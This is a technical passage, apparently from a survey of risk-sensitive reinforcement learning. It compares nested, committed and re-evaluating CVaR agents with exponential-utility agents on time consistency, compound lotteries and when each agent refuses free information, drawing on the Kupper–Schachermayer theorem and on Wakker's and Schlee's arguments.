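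The last row is the lowest because, once the agent knows there is a loss, that loss has a 47% chance of being 100. This more than fills the worst 20%, so the agent values every loss as a loss of 100, even those that will turn out to be 50. In the second row, losses of 100 fill only half the tail of the second draw, and the rest is zeros that would hardly count in the whole lottery.

The difference again comes from the opponents' limits, and either opponent can be the stronger one. At alpha = 0.2, the static measure's opponent can multiply the probability of a complete path by at most 5. To produce −70, it lowers the chance of reaching the second draw from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the chance of losing 100 there from 0.1 to 0.9, a factor of 9 in one step, which is more than the nested agent's opponent is allowed. In the last row, the nested agent's opponent stays within its limit at each step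 but multiplies the overall probability of losing 100 by more than 10.

The nested agent gives up the principle that decision theorists call the reduction of compound lotteries, under which a lottery played in stages is exactly as good as a single draw with the same final probabilities. The committed and re-evaluating agents both respect this principle when they compare plans at the start. The nested agent keeps its plans and, as a consequentialist would, ignores risks that did not materialize, but it has to care about how a lottery is divided into stages.

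This can change the agent's choices as well as its values. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example had to make both decisions at A, and a single draw then determined the outcome. Going right and then left would have a CVaR of 0.7, and going right twice would have a CVaR of 0. The nested agent would choose to go right and then left, because with only one step the nested measure is the same as ordinary CVaR. When B is a separate stage, it chooses to go right twice.

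An engineer can therefore change a nested agent's behaviour by accident when changing the time step. Splitting one step into two makes no difference if the agent learns nothing in between, since the CVaR of a known amount is that amount. If the agent learns something, the value can shift in either direction. When a return is the sum of n independent, identically distributed normal pieces, nested CVaR subtracts a penalty from the mean that is √n times the static penalty. At the same alpha, a robot that observes its position 100 times a second could be ten times as averse to the same drift as one that observes it once a second.

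### Three agents in a gridworld

Gagne and Dayan also compared the committed, re-evaluating and nested agents in a gridworld, a small map of cells that the agent crosses one move at a time. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move left or right. Leaving the map on the right is the goal and gives 3, and leaving on the left counts as quitting and gives −2. Each move can go wrong and push the agent down a row, and falling off the bottom into a pit gives −15. Moves to the right go wrong twice as often as moves to the left, so the goal is the riskier destination. Gagne and Dayan computed each agent's policy from the known probabilities at alpha = 0.18.

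The committed agent heads for the goal from every cell, even in the bottom row, right above the pit. If it had started in the bottom row with the same alpha, it would have tried to quit. The re-evaluating agent sets out for the goal but turns back towards the left exit once errors have pushed it into a lower row. The nested agent quits from the start.

Under the nested agent's objective, the pit already outweighs the goal in the first cell, because the risk of each further slip adds to the risk of the last. Its choice is therefore consistent with its objective, though it looks timid beside the others. The re-evaluating agent behaves least coherently, because it accepts the risk of the journey and then gives up the reward that justified it.

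Gagne and Dayan designed the map to make the three agents behave differently. At much lower or higher values of alpha, the policies largely agree, with all three agents either quitting or pursuing the goal. They report that continuing to the goal gives a better CVaR, measured from the start, than quitting partway. But they computed the committed policy using the risk-level method with 21 levels, so another policy might do even better.

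### What a nested value means

Nested values can reflect distant losses even though each calculation looks only one step ahead. A loss four steps away was enough to make the agent give up a certain 4. But each calculation discards the spread of outcomes behind the next state's value, so it cannot account for risks at different steps that offset one another. Looking further ahead would not fix this, because the agent would still summarise each later state in one number.

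The objection that nested values are hard to interpret is stronger. An engineer can check static CVaR at 0.1 by averaging the worst tenth of returns, but can't check nested CVaR this way because it isn't the average of any fixed fraction of episodes. Shapiro and Li cite a theorem showing that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the mean and the worst case give the same answer whether an agent applies them once to the whole return or nests suitable one-step measures of the same kind. So no choice of one-step coherent measures can reproduce static CVaR at a level strictly between those extremes.

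In terms of the opponent, a nested value is the mean return that the agent can guarantee if every transition probability is wrong by up to a factor of 1/alpha in the most harmful way. This guarantee is natural when the model's errors at different steps are unrelated and potentially large. It is a poor match for the goal of an owner who trusts the probabilities and only wants fewer bad episodes. That owner has to tune a nested agent's alpha by trial and error, and may have to retune it whenever the time step or episode length changes.

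## Keeping to expected utility: the exponential case

The mean and the worst case are the only coherent risk measures whose static and nested values agree. If a designer drops the requirement that doubling every return doubles the value, the two values also agree for a family of measures from expected utility theory.

### Risk aversion in the utility function

Economists usually take risk aversion to reflect how much different outcomes matter. A driver who pays more for insurance than the average loss minds the last $1,000 of a large loss more than the first. A utility function can represent this without giving bad outcomes extra weight, so how much an outcome counts depends only on the outcome and its probability. Under CVaR, it also depends on what else could have happened, and this dependence caused the reversal in the two-stage example. Yaari's dual theory instead keeps utility linear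 in money and represents all risk aversion through the weighting of probabilities.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, write the exponential utility of a return z as (1 − e^(−βz))/β. For a risk-averse agent β is positive, and each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. The entropic risk measure (ERM) converts mean utility back into units of return, by finding the sure return that the agent likes exactly as much as the gamble:

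ERM(Z) = −(1/β) × log E[e^(−βZ)]

This approaches the mean return as β falls towards 0 and the worst possible return as β grows. For normally distributed returns, it equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

With β = 0.0001 per dollar, the driver from the earlier example values going uninsured at −295, the policy with the $2,000 deductible at −288 and the one with the $100 deductible at −330, so the driver chooses the $2,000 deductible. A 90% chance of a job abroad adds the same term to each average inside the logarithm, so it cannot change the ranking, and the driver makes the same choice in January and in February.

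### Static and nested values

Let r be the next reward, s′ the next state, Z′ the return from s′ onwards, and V(s′) the entropic value of Z′ given s′. By definition, the mean of e^(−βZ′) given s′ is e^(−βV(s′)), so

E[e^(−β(r + Z′))] = E[e^(−βr) × E(e^(−βZ′) | s′)] = E[e^(−β(r + V(s′)))]

ERM(r + Z′) = ERM(r + V(s′))

The left side of the last line is the static value and the right side is the nested value. They are equal because the exponential of a sum is a product, and because averaging the conditional means gives the overall mean.

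In the two-stage example, going left at A is worth −4 for any β. The table gives the other two plans.

| Plan | β = 0.5, from A | β = 0.5, from B | β = 1, from A | β = 1, from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A, right at B | 1.683 | 0 | 1.506 | 0 |
| Right at A, left at B | 1.769 | 0.403 | 1.475 | −0.068 |

The agent follows its plan when it reaches B, going left at β = 0.5 and right at β = 1. Its preference switches at a β of about 0.93, whether it is at A or at B. Working backwards also gives the correct totals. At β = 1, replacing the gamble at B with a sure −0.068 gives 1.475 at A, the same as the calculation from the full distribution. By contrast, nested CVaR at 0.1 valued this plan at −2, while static CVaR valued it at 0.7.

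Caution also doesn't build up from one step to the next under exponential utility. In the longer version of the tree, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5 made the nested CVaR agent accept a sure loss of 4. An exponential-utility agent with β = 1 values going right twice in that tree at 1.44, and it would take the sure loss only if β were above about 9.2. The order in which the agent receives information doesn't change its valuation either. With β = 0.02, it values the lottery over losses of 50 and 100 at −27.9, whatever it learns first.

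Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, recall a formula that explains this in terms of an opponent who changes the probabilities. CVaR's opponent can multiply a probability by at most 1/alpha. The exponential agent's opponent has no such limit but is penalized by 1/β times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the true ones. When β = 1 and the plan is to go right and then left, the opponent raises the probability of −2 from 1% to about 32% and lowers the probability of 2 from 90% to about 53%. Relative entropy adds up across steps, so the total penalty is the same whether it is applied at each step or once at the end.

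### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Kupper and Schachermayer proved that no other family would do. They consider a risk measure that an agent can apply at any time, in a world with fresh, continuously distributed randomness at every step. In this report's terms, where higher is better, their conditions are:

- A sure 0 is worth 0, and adding an amount the agent already knows adds exactly that amount to the value.
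- A return that is at least as good as another in every case is worth at least as much.
- Any loss with a positive probability brings the value below 0, if there is nothing to offset it.
- The value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total return.
- Replacing the return with what it will be worth at some later time leaves its value at the start unchanged.

A risk measure meets all five conditions if and only if it is the entropic measure for some β. This measure equals the mean at β = 0 and approaches the worst case as β goes to infinity. Negative values of β, which make an agent seek risk, also qualify unless the designer requires the measure to favour diversification. CVaR meets every condition except the last of the five.

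The proof starts with a fair coin that wins or loses a tiny amount. The agent needs a certain sure payment to toss it, and exactly one β gives the same payment. The agent requires this payment at every toss, whatever it has already won or lost, so a series of compensated tosses is worth its starting amount under any stopping rule. Such a series can reproduce other lotteries. For a lottery over two amounts, the agent starts between them and stops on reaching either, and repeating this along a tree covers lotteries with more outcomes. The copy becomes arbitrarily accurate as the tosses get smaller. The copy and the original have the same odds, so the measure must assign them the same value, and exponential utility gives the value of the copy.

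Cheridito and Kupper (2010) confirm in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* that time consistency alone still allows any nesting of one-step measures. The distribution condition, which requires the value to depend only on the overall odds, eliminates all of these except the entropic family. Choosing a different measure for later steps does not avoid this restriction, because the proof shows that the later measure must value a fresh lottery exactly as the first one does.

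β must also stay constant. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves that a constant β is enough for time consistency, and the two-stage example shows what can happen otherwise. An agent with β = 0.5 at A and β = 1 at B would plan to go left at B and then go right.

The theorem is about measures that must work in every possible decision tree, so CVaR may still cause no trouble in a particular environment. In the two-stage example, it causes none when alpha is very low or fairly high.

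### Three demands on an agent

It seems reasonable to demand that an agent ignore branches that did not occur, judge compound lotteries by their overall odds, and keep to its plans. Kupper and Schachermayer's definition of time consistency includes the first demand, since it requires two returns that agree in every case still possible to have the same value from then on. The theorem implies that an agent that ranks returns by CVaR at a level strictly between the extremes cannot meet all three demands in every tree, and each of the other designs gives up a different one.

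| Agent | Ignores branches that did not occur | Treats compound lotteries by their overall odds | Keeps to its plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluating | yes | yes | no |
| Committed | no | yes | yes |
| Nested | yes | no | yes |
| Exponential-utility | yes | yes | yes |

The theorem does not apply to the committed agent, because the agent's threshold b depends on outcomes that are no longer possible. The theorem therefore gives no reason to adopt exponential utility to anyone who accepts Machina's defence of such agents. Someone who accepts all three demands does have a strong argument for exponential utility, and the resulting agent also has no reason to refuse free information. But meeting the three demands has drawbacks too.

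### The unit of reward

Under the entropic measure, an agent may prefer one gamble when it counts payoffs in dollars and another when it counts them in cents, as Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) point out in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*. For example, with β = 0.0001 and payoffs in cents, every loss is numerically 100 times larger, and the driver buys the $100 deductible instead of the $2,000 one.

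The rule behind this is

ERM at β of (c × Z) = c × ERM at (β × c) of Z.

An engineer who multiplies all rewards by 100 should therefore divide β by 100, and the agent will behave as before. This is easy for a single rescaling, but a β that works in one environment is a poor guide to the right β in another with different stakes. Changing the risk measure does not fully solve the problem because, according to *RASR* (2022), the mean and the minimum are the only convex risk measures that depend only on the total return, are time-consistent, and scale with the reward.

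### Discounting

Discounting multiplies later rewards by powers of γ, so it changes their scale at every step. By the rule above, a fixed β at the start becomes an effective β of βγ^t at step t. Hau and colleagues used this to derive an exact backward calculation for the entropic value of a discounted return:

The value V at step t in state s is the maximum over actions of the ERM, with risk parameter βγ^t, of [r + γ × (V at step t + 1 in state s′)].

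An exponential-utility agent with discounting keeps to its plans only if it counts the steps since the start, though it does not have to remember its past rewards. Suppose the two-stage example has β = 1 and γ = 0.9, so that rewards at B are multiplied by 0.9. From A, going right and then left is worth 1.519, and going right twice is worth 1.506, so the agent plans to go left at B. When it arrives, its effective β is 0.9, below the switching point of 0.93, so it goes left. If it instead reset β to 1 at B, it would go right and abandon its plan. Like the committed agent, it may behave differently today depending on when it started.

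The effective β also shrinks towards 0, so the agent ends up nearly risk-neutral. Discounting makes a distant crash matter less to an ordinary agent, but doesn't change how it weighs a crash against a gain at the same date. For the exponential-utility agent, discounting changes that trade-off too. Hau and colleagues use this effect to save computation. They plan with the correct effective β for a limited number of steps, T, and then switch to the ordinary risk-neutral policy. The loss from switching is at most βγ^(2T)/8 times the square of the range of possible returns. Moghimi and colleagues prove a similar result for other smooth utility functions and other forms of discounting.

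Another solution is to keep β fixed and nest the entropic measure with the discount factor outside it:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of r + γ × ERM at β of V(s′).

The best action then depends only on the state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, adopt a recursion of this kind because optimising the discounted return directly can lead to time-inconsistent behaviour and to policies that change over time. But with γ below 1, the nested value is no longer the entropic value of the return, and the agent no longer judges compound lotteries by their overall odds. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the gamble on the left at B, paid two steps from now, is worth 0.027 if the agent learns the result one step early and −0.055 if it learns the result only on payment. The agent would therefore accept the gamble in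 the first case and refuse it in the second, though the payments and their odds are the same.

Learning this nested objective can also take a lot of data. Bahrami and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent can sample the result of any action in any state. They prove that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to e^(β/(1 − γ)), apart from slower-growing factors, and earlier work showed that no method can avoid this exponential. At β = 1, the factor is about 22,000 for γ = 0.9 and about 485 million for γ = 0.95. These settings are demanding because returns can reach 10 and 20, respectively. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is only 2.7.

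### The worst 10%

An engineer who wants a good average over the worst 10% of episodes can't get it by setting β. Hau and colleagues needed an entropic agent to compare with others at a 10% tail, and they chose β = 0.5 arbitrarily because there is no general method for matching β to a tail level. The measures also respond differently to severe losses. Thoppe and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 in which a risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the agent loses 10 at every later step. A risk-neutral agent takes the risk. With their parameter θ at 0.1 (a β of about 0.11), the risky action is worth −47.6. The CVaR at 0.1 of taking the risk once and then playing safe is only −8, because CVaR multiplies the probability of the disaster by no more than 10.

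A designer can also choose β by deciding what risk of loss no prize could justify. If L is at least log(1/p)/β, an exponential-utility agent prefers a sure 0 to any gamble with a probability p of losing L, however large the prize. A designer who would never accept a 1% chance of losing 100 could therefore set β to log(100)/100, or about 0.046.

The entropic measure also does not account for risks averaging out. The value of a sum of independent rewards is the sum of their values, so without discounting, an agent that refuses a gamble once will refuse a thousand independent copies of it. In Yu and Shen's chain, with normally distributed rewards, an agent with β = 0.1 values the risky reward at 1.7 and the safe one at 2.0, so it takes the safe one however long the chain is, as the nested CVaR agent does. A defender of exponential utility can reply that the spread of the total keeps growing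 with the chain and shrinks only relative to the mean. This reply will be more convincing to an owner who fears large absolute losses than to one who worries about the worst tenth of episodes.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR), the relative of CVaR mentioned earlier, offers a partial bridge:

EVaR(Z) = the maximum over β of { ERM(Z) − (1/β) × log(1/alpha) }

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same alpha. Optimising it means maximising over both β and policies, so Hau and colleagues solve the problem for a grid of β values and keep the best policy. The agent fixes β at the start, as the committed CVaR agent fixes b, and then follows the exponential-utility policy for that β without needing to track its rewards. EVaR is not time-consistent, though, and an agent that chose a new β at every step could abandon its plan.

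Hau and colleagues tested this on five small problems, including two about managing inventory. Measured by CVaR over the worst 10% of simulated episodes, their method was best or tied for best on three and close to the best on the others. On one inventory problem it scored 76.6, against 56.0 for the agent with β fixed at 0.5 and 0 for nested CVaR. The only comparison method designed for static CVaR was the flawed one that tracks the risk level, so the tests don't compare EVaR with tracking the reward so far. EVaR is also not always a close substitute for CVaR. In the two-stage example at alpha = 0.1, EVaR values going right and then left at about −0.63, while CVaR values it at 0.7, and EVaR favours going right twice.

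### Other utility functions

The exponential form follows partly from the condition that adding a known amount to the outcome raises its value by exactly that amount. Under this condition, an agent is equally averse to a given gamble whether it has already collected 10 or 10,000. Kupper and Schachermayer prove a second theorem without it. Under some technical assumptions, a time-consistent measure that depends only on the distribution must be the certainty equivalent under expected utility, but the utility function can be any continuous, strictly increasing one. With logarithmic utility, for instance, a gamble over a fixed sum becomes more acceptable as the agent gets richer.

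Such an agent needs to know its reward so far. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that without this extra variable, exponential utility and its limit, the mean, are the only continuous objectives for which backward updates can guarantee the best policy. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds the variable, which lets it cover expected utilities with bounded slope and handle CVaR with an outer search like the committed agent's.

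Remembering rewards is a much smaller concession than the committed agent makes, because those rewards happened and are part of the final total, whereas the committed agent's b also reflects outcomes that did not occur. If the designer fixes b in advance instead of letting the agent choose it, the committed agent's problem reduces to maximising expected utility. An engineer who can specify what total is too low can therefore penalise shortfalls directly and still have an agent that keeps to its plans. However, this agent cannot adjust the threshold so that it always marks off the worst 10% of outcomes.

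## When each kind of agent refuses free information

In the insurance example, the driver re-evaluated the choice after every piece of news and preferred not to answer a phone call that would have revealed whether the job abroad had come through. The committed and nested agents both keep to their plans, so neither has to guard against a later change of mind. The committed agent does not refuse free information, but the nested agent can refuse the same information as the re-evaluating agent.

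### From a violated axiom to a refused signal

Wakker's argument starts with a person who violates the independence axiom. The person prefers L₂ to L₁, but prefers "L₁ with probability p, otherwise L₃" to "L₂ with probability p, otherwise L₃". A chance event with probability p, such as the roll of a die, decides whether the choice between L₁ and L₂ matters. Before choosing, the person may find out at no cost whether the event has happened. The argument has four steps:

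1. Without the news, the person chooses the mixture that contains L₁, because they prefer it.
2. With the news, the person faces a plain choice between L₁ and L₂ if the event has happened, and takes L₂. If it has not happened, they get L₃ and have nothing to choose.
3. Accepting the news therefore gives the person L₂ with probability p and L₃ otherwise, which is the mixture they like less.
4. The person can work this out in advance, so they decline the news.

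The argument strengthens an older defence of the axiom, according to which it should not matter whether chance or the chooser moves first. The philosopher Edward McClennen had rejected that defence because he thought the whole distribution of outcomes matters before chance moves but not afterwards. Wakker adds that someone who thinks this way will strictly prefer to choose first, and so without knowing how chance will turn out.

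Step 4 assumes that the person foresees the later choice but cannot bind it. A referee suspected that the argument also assumed time consistency. Wakker replied that it assumes only that the person will take L₂ once they prefer it. They need not approve of this in advance, and might well commit to L₁ now if they could. If he had assumed that people always approve of their later choices, the argument would have had no force, because that is more or less equivalent to the independence axiom.

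Wakker concedes that his reasoning may look circular, since he can attribute any apparent counterexample to some hidden effect of the news on the person's desires. This is less of a worry for a trained agent, because its designer has written down the reward function and anyone can check whether a signal changes the rewards.

### The re-evaluating agent

Gagne and Dayan's two-stage example contains the preferences that Wakker's argument requires. Suppose the agent has gone right at A. It can choose between left and right now, without knowing whether it has landed in B, and the choice will take effect only if it has. Or it can find out whether it is in B before choosing. L₁ is the gamble on the left, L₂ is the sure 0 on the right, L₃ is the sure 2, and p is 0.1.

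At alpha = 0.1, an agent that chooses without looking has a CVaR of 0.7 if it goes left and 0 if it goes right, so its value without the signal is 0.7. If it looks first, it goes right when it finds itself in B, and its CVaR from the start is 0. The value of the signal is the agent's value with it minus its value without it, which is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. A sophisticated re-evaluating agent therefore refuses the signal and would give up any sure amount below 0.7 to avoid it.

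The agent can learn this refusal without being programmed to refuse. Suppose an engineer trains it with the method of Dabney and colleagues and gives it three actions: commit to left, commit to right, or look first. The learned distributions for these actions have CVaRs of 0.7, 0 and 0 respectively, so the agent learns not to look.

A naive re-evaluating agent assumes it will go left after looking, so it values looking and refusing equally, at 0.7, and has no reason to refuse. But if it looks, it goes right at B, and the resulting policy is worth 0. An owner who cares about the worst 10% of whole episodes is therefore better off with the agent that refuses the signal.

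The sophisticated agent loses 1 − 0.03/alpha by looking at the signal first when alpha is between 0.03 and 0.1, and 0.07/alpha when alpha is between 0.1 and 0.3. The loss is largest when alpha is 0.1. When alpha is below 0.03 or above 0.3, the agent makes the same choice with or without the signal, so the signal is worth 0.

The value of information also depends on what the signal reveals. In Wakker's set-up, a single event determines whether the choice matters. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, considers a case where each option has its own draw. Suppose left leads to the gamble with probability 0.1, right leads to the sure 0 with probability 0.1, the two draws are independent, and each option otherwise pays 2. An agent that sees both draws can pick an option that pays 2 unless both draws are bad, which happens 1% of the time. Its CVaR is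 then (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 2) / 0.1 = 1.8, so the information is worth 1.1 even to a re-evaluating agent.

The agent would also accept a different signal in the original tree. Suppose it can learn what the outcome of the gamble on the left would be, but not whether it is in B. It then chooses left if the outcome would be 1 and right if it would be −2. The possible returns are 2, 1 and 0, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, so the CVaR rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The re-evaluating agent therefore refuses only information that would make it abandon a good plan.

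### Why the committed agent never loses

The signal about B is worth 0 to the committed agent. It plans at the start to go left if it learns that it is in B, and it follows that plan, which gives a CVaR of 0.7.

A short proof shows that no free signal can have a negative value for this agent. Without the signal, the agent picks one action a. With it, the agent can follow any rule δ that assigns an action to each possible signal. One such rule is to take action a whatever the signal turns out to be. The signal costs nothing and changes nothing else, so this rule produces exactly the same distribution of returns as choosing a blind. Every blind choice is therefore still available, and

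the maximum over δ of CVaR(Z with rule δ) ≥ the maximum over a of CVaR(Z with action a).

The proof uses no property specific to CVaR, so the result holds for any static risk measure, including value at risk, as long as the agent carries out the rule it chose at the start. Schlee reports that Machina made this point against Wakker, arguing that people who violate the independence axiom never have to refuse free information if they also give up consequentialism, the view that only what can still happen should matter.

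A signal can also arrive without warning, after the agent has already fixed its threshold b. Suppose the agent's current plan has a mean shortfall of S below b, so that its CVaR is b − S/alpha. With b fixed, minimising the expected shortfall is a form of expected-utility maximisation, so free information cannot make the agent worse off by that measure. The mean shortfall therefore falls to some S′ no greater than S, and the formula at b now gives b − S′/alpha, which is no lower than before. The CVaR of the new behaviour is the maximum of this formula over all thresholds, so it is at least as high. The agent cannot lose, but it may gain less than if it had known about the signal from the start, because the old b may no longer be the best threshold.

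The agent loses this protection if it resets b after the signal. It then behaves like the re-evaluating agent, and the signal about B is again worth −0.7. Switching to another risk measure on arrival is not a general remedy. Shapiro and Li construct later measures that keep a given plan optimal, provided no other plan is uniformly better, but an engineer must know the plan before choosing the measure. In the two-stage example, using the mean as the risk measure at B would work.

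### The freedom to ignore a signal

The proof depends on the agent's freedom to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* proves a similar result for a decision-maker who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. This decision-maker judges each policy in advance by its lowest mean across all the probability models that fit the evidence. The signal's value is at least zero if the available policies include those that ignore the signal, but it can be negative otherwise.

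The paper's example has a safe action that pays 0 and a bet that pays 1 if a hidden state matches the signal and −1 if it does not. The signal's two values are equally likely. In one model the state always matches the signal, and in the other it never does. Without the signal, the safe action guarantees a mean of 0 and the bet guarantees only −1. If the decision-maker sees the signal and must bet on one value and play safe on the other, the mean is 0.5 in the first model and −0.5 in the second. The guaranteed mean therefore falls from 0 to −0.5, which makes the value of the signal −0.5. If the decision-maker is allowed to ignore the signal, its value returns to 0.

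CVaR has the same form, with an opponent choosing the probabilities, so the result agrees with the proof for the committed agent. It also suggests viewing the re-evaluating agent's later choices as a constraint on its plans. The rules allow the agent to go left at B, but at A it can predict that it won't, which rules out the plan as effectively as a ban would.

According to the paper, someone deciding whether to fund research can always ignore the findings, so information never has negative value in that setting. Similarly, a policy network trained on whole-episode CVaR can give an extra input zero weight, so adding the input cannot lower the best CVaR the network can reach, although training might take longer.

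### Expected utility

The exponential-utility agent has no reason to refuse free information, even if it can't commit to a rule in advance. It ranks left and right at B the same way before and after the news, so it follows the rule it would have chosen beforehand. In the two-stage example, the signal about B is worth exactly 0 to it at any β.

In Wakker's decision tree, information has no value to an expected-utility maximiser because the news never changes what the agent does. David Kelsey, an economist who contributed to the same commentaries, concluded from this tree that such an agent attaches no value to information, but that does not hold in general. At β = 1, the agent values a blind choice at 1.506. If it can learn what the gamble on the left would yield, it values the choice at 1.802.

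In the earlier example with discounting (β = 1 and γ = 0.9), the signal about B is worth 0 to an agent that counts its steps correctly. An agent that wrongly resets β on arrival at B abandons its plan, so the signal would be worth −0.013 to it.

### The nested agent and the timing of news

The value the nested agent assigns to a blind choice depends on when the result arrives. If a single draw determines the outcome, left is worth 0.7, as under ordinary CVaR. If the agent learns about B first, it chooses right at B, and the whole problem is worth 0. The signal is therefore worth −0.7, the same as for the sophisticated re-evaluating agent.

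The nested agent is time-consistent, so it has no objection to what it will do after receiving the information. It refuses the information because receiving it lowers the agent's valuation, even if its actions stay the same. Suppose an engineer forces both agents to go left at B. At the start, the re-evaluating agent values this at 0.7, whether or not it will learn about B along the way. The nested agent values it at 0.7 if it will learn only the final result, and at −2 if it will learn about B first.

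This makes the nested agent averse to free information in more cases. At alpha = 0.5, all the agents that use CVaR go left with or without the signal. The re-evaluating agent is indifferent to the signal. The nested agent values the blind choice at 1.74 and the informed one at 1.68, so it prefers not to know, even though the signal would change neither its action nor its reward. In this tree, it is averse to the signal at every alpha strictly between 0.03 and 1.

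Refusing the information helps only if it keeps the agent from learning B before the final result. If the agent will learn B by then anyway, choosing left without knowing B is worth −2 and choosing right is worth 0. The agent then chooses right and is indifferent to learning B before it chooses. In most simulated environments, an agent sees its state at every step and cannot decline to. The problem can arise when the agent controls its own sensors or decides how often to check them.

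Pflug and Römisch, in *The role of information in multi-period risk measurement*, study the same effect without any decisions. They call a measure information-monotone if learning more along the way never lowers the value of a given stream of payments, and they consider this requirement rather fundamental. Nested CVaR does not meet it. In their example, a payment is 3 with probability 0.81, 2 with probability 0.09, 1 with probability 0.09 and 0 with probability 0.01. If the result is revealed all at once, the CVaR at alpha = 0.1 is 0.9. Suppose instead that it is revealed in two stages. With probability 0.9, the first stage leaves a 90% chance of 3 and a 10% chance of 1; otherwise, it leaves a 90% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of 0. These two positions have CVaRs of 1 and 0, so the nested value is 0. Someone could therefore make an unacceptable position acceptable by ignoring available information.

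Early news can also raise a nested value. In the earlier lottery over losses of 50 and 100, first learning whether the loss was 50 raised the nested value from −70 to −50. The agent would therefore pay up to 20 for the news, even though it could not act on it. A nested agent might also avoid a signal that it could use.

*Are time consistent valuations information monotone?* (Kovacevic and Pflug, 2014) reports that few valuations are both time-consistent and information-monotone. By its result, when an agent nests the same distortion measure at every step, only the mean and the worst case have both properties. The entropic measure is not a distortion measure, and it has both properties because, without discounting, its value does not depend on the order in which news arrives.

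An engineer can also get an agent to accept information by averaging over the news and applying CVaR only to the uncertainty that remains. Pflug and Römisch prove that this combination is information-monotone. In the two-stage example, the agent values a blind choice at 0.7. With the signal, it would go right at B, for a value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, so it accepts the signal. But the averaging makes the agent risk-neutral about whether it lands in B, so the CVaR of its whole episode falls from 0.7 to 0, which its owner may not want.

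### Learning everything at once

The signal about B is only partial information, because the agent still does not know how the gamble will turn out. Schlee (1991), in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, asked whether Wakker's result still holds when a signal removes all uncertainty. He kept the consequentialism that Machina rejected, and assumed that the agent's preferences are continuous and depend only on the distribution of final outcomes. Under these conditions, an agent never refuses perfect information if and only if it satisfies a weak dominance axiom, under which replacing each outcome of a lottery with one at least as good never makes the lottery worse.

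A fully informed agent takes the best available outcome each time, so its outcome is at least as good in every case as that of any blind choice. If the agent satisfies dominance, it therefore values the informed choice at least as highly. Conversely, suppose an agent violates dominance by preferring a lottery Z to a lottery Z′ that is at least as good in every case. If it must choose between them blind, it picks Z. If it is fully informed, it takes the outcome from Z′ in every case, because that outcome is at least as good, and so ends up with the lottery it likes less.

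CVaR satisfies dominance, one of the conditions for a coherent risk measure, but the mean minus the variance does not. Suppose an agent maximising the mean minus the variance can choose between a sure 0 and an option that pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The option has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so its value is −20, and an agent that can't see the coin takes the sure 0. An agent that sees the coin first and then re-evaluates will take the 10 whenever it comes up heads. Before seeing the coin, the agent values that policy at −20, so it would rather not see it.

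In the two-stage example, perfect information reveals both whether the agent is in B and what the gamble on the left would pay. The agent gets 2 if it is not in B, 1 if it is in B and the gamble would pay, and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR at alpha = 0.1 rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

The table compares the agents when they receive different signals before choosing. The CVaR agents use α = 0.1, and the exponential-utility agent uses β = 1.

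| Agent | No signal | Whether it is in B | What left would pay | Both facts together | Both facts, one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluating, sophisticated | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Re-evaluating, naive | 0.7 | 0 (expects 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Committed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nested | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Exponential-utility | 1.506 | 1.506 | 1.802 | 1.802 | 1.802 |

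The last column shows the limits of Schlee's theorem for the nested agent. Suppose the agent learns whether it is in B, then learns what the gamble would yield, and only then chooses. Once it knows it is in B, it will get 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which CVaR values at 0. At the start, it therefore has a 10% chance of reaching a state worth 0, so its initial value is also 0. The agent has the same facts as before when it chooses, and it makes the same choices, but the value falls from 0.9 to 0 and the agent would rather choose without the information. Reversing the order of the two facts also gives 0. Schlee's theorem does not apply because a nested agent's value for a staged lottery depends on more than the lottery's final distribution.

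The re-evaluating agent can also do badly when information comes in stages and it is allowed to stop after the first fact. Once it knows it is in B, the worst 10% of outcomes are 0 whether or not it learns about the gamble. The remaining fact therefore has no value to it, and the program's tie-breaking rule determines whether the policy is worth 0.9 or 0. For the committed agent, with b = 1, the remaining fact would cut the mean shortfall at B from 0.3 to 0.1, so it continues.

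Schlee thought his theorem partly answered the objection to theories that reject the independence axiom, since agents refuse free information only when it is imperfect. This answer is of limited help for machines, because almost everything an agent learns from its sensors is imperfect information.

Still, caution can make information more valuable. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 on heads and −1 on tails, and another gives the reverse. With a fair coin, an agent that maximises the mean values a blind choice at 0 and an informed one at 1, so seeing the coin is worth 1. For any of the CVaR agents at alpha = 0.1, a blind choice is worth −1 and an informed one is worth 1, so seeing the coin is worth 2. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* uses the same pair of actions to show that a decision-maker who guards against every possible probability can value perfect information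 at twice the maximum value it could have for anyone with a single probability.

### Whether the refusal is reasonable

Wakker hoped his result would support the independence axiom, because an agent following a good theory of choice should always welcome free information. Sobel agreed that the result challenges those who think violations of the axiom can be rational, and he advised them to examine closely the arguments that declining free information is never reasonable. He also proposed a more provocative version, which Wakker preferred to his own, in which the chance event has already happened when the agent decides whether to ask about it. In the two-stage example, the agent is then already either in B or not, and it would still rather choose before finding out which.

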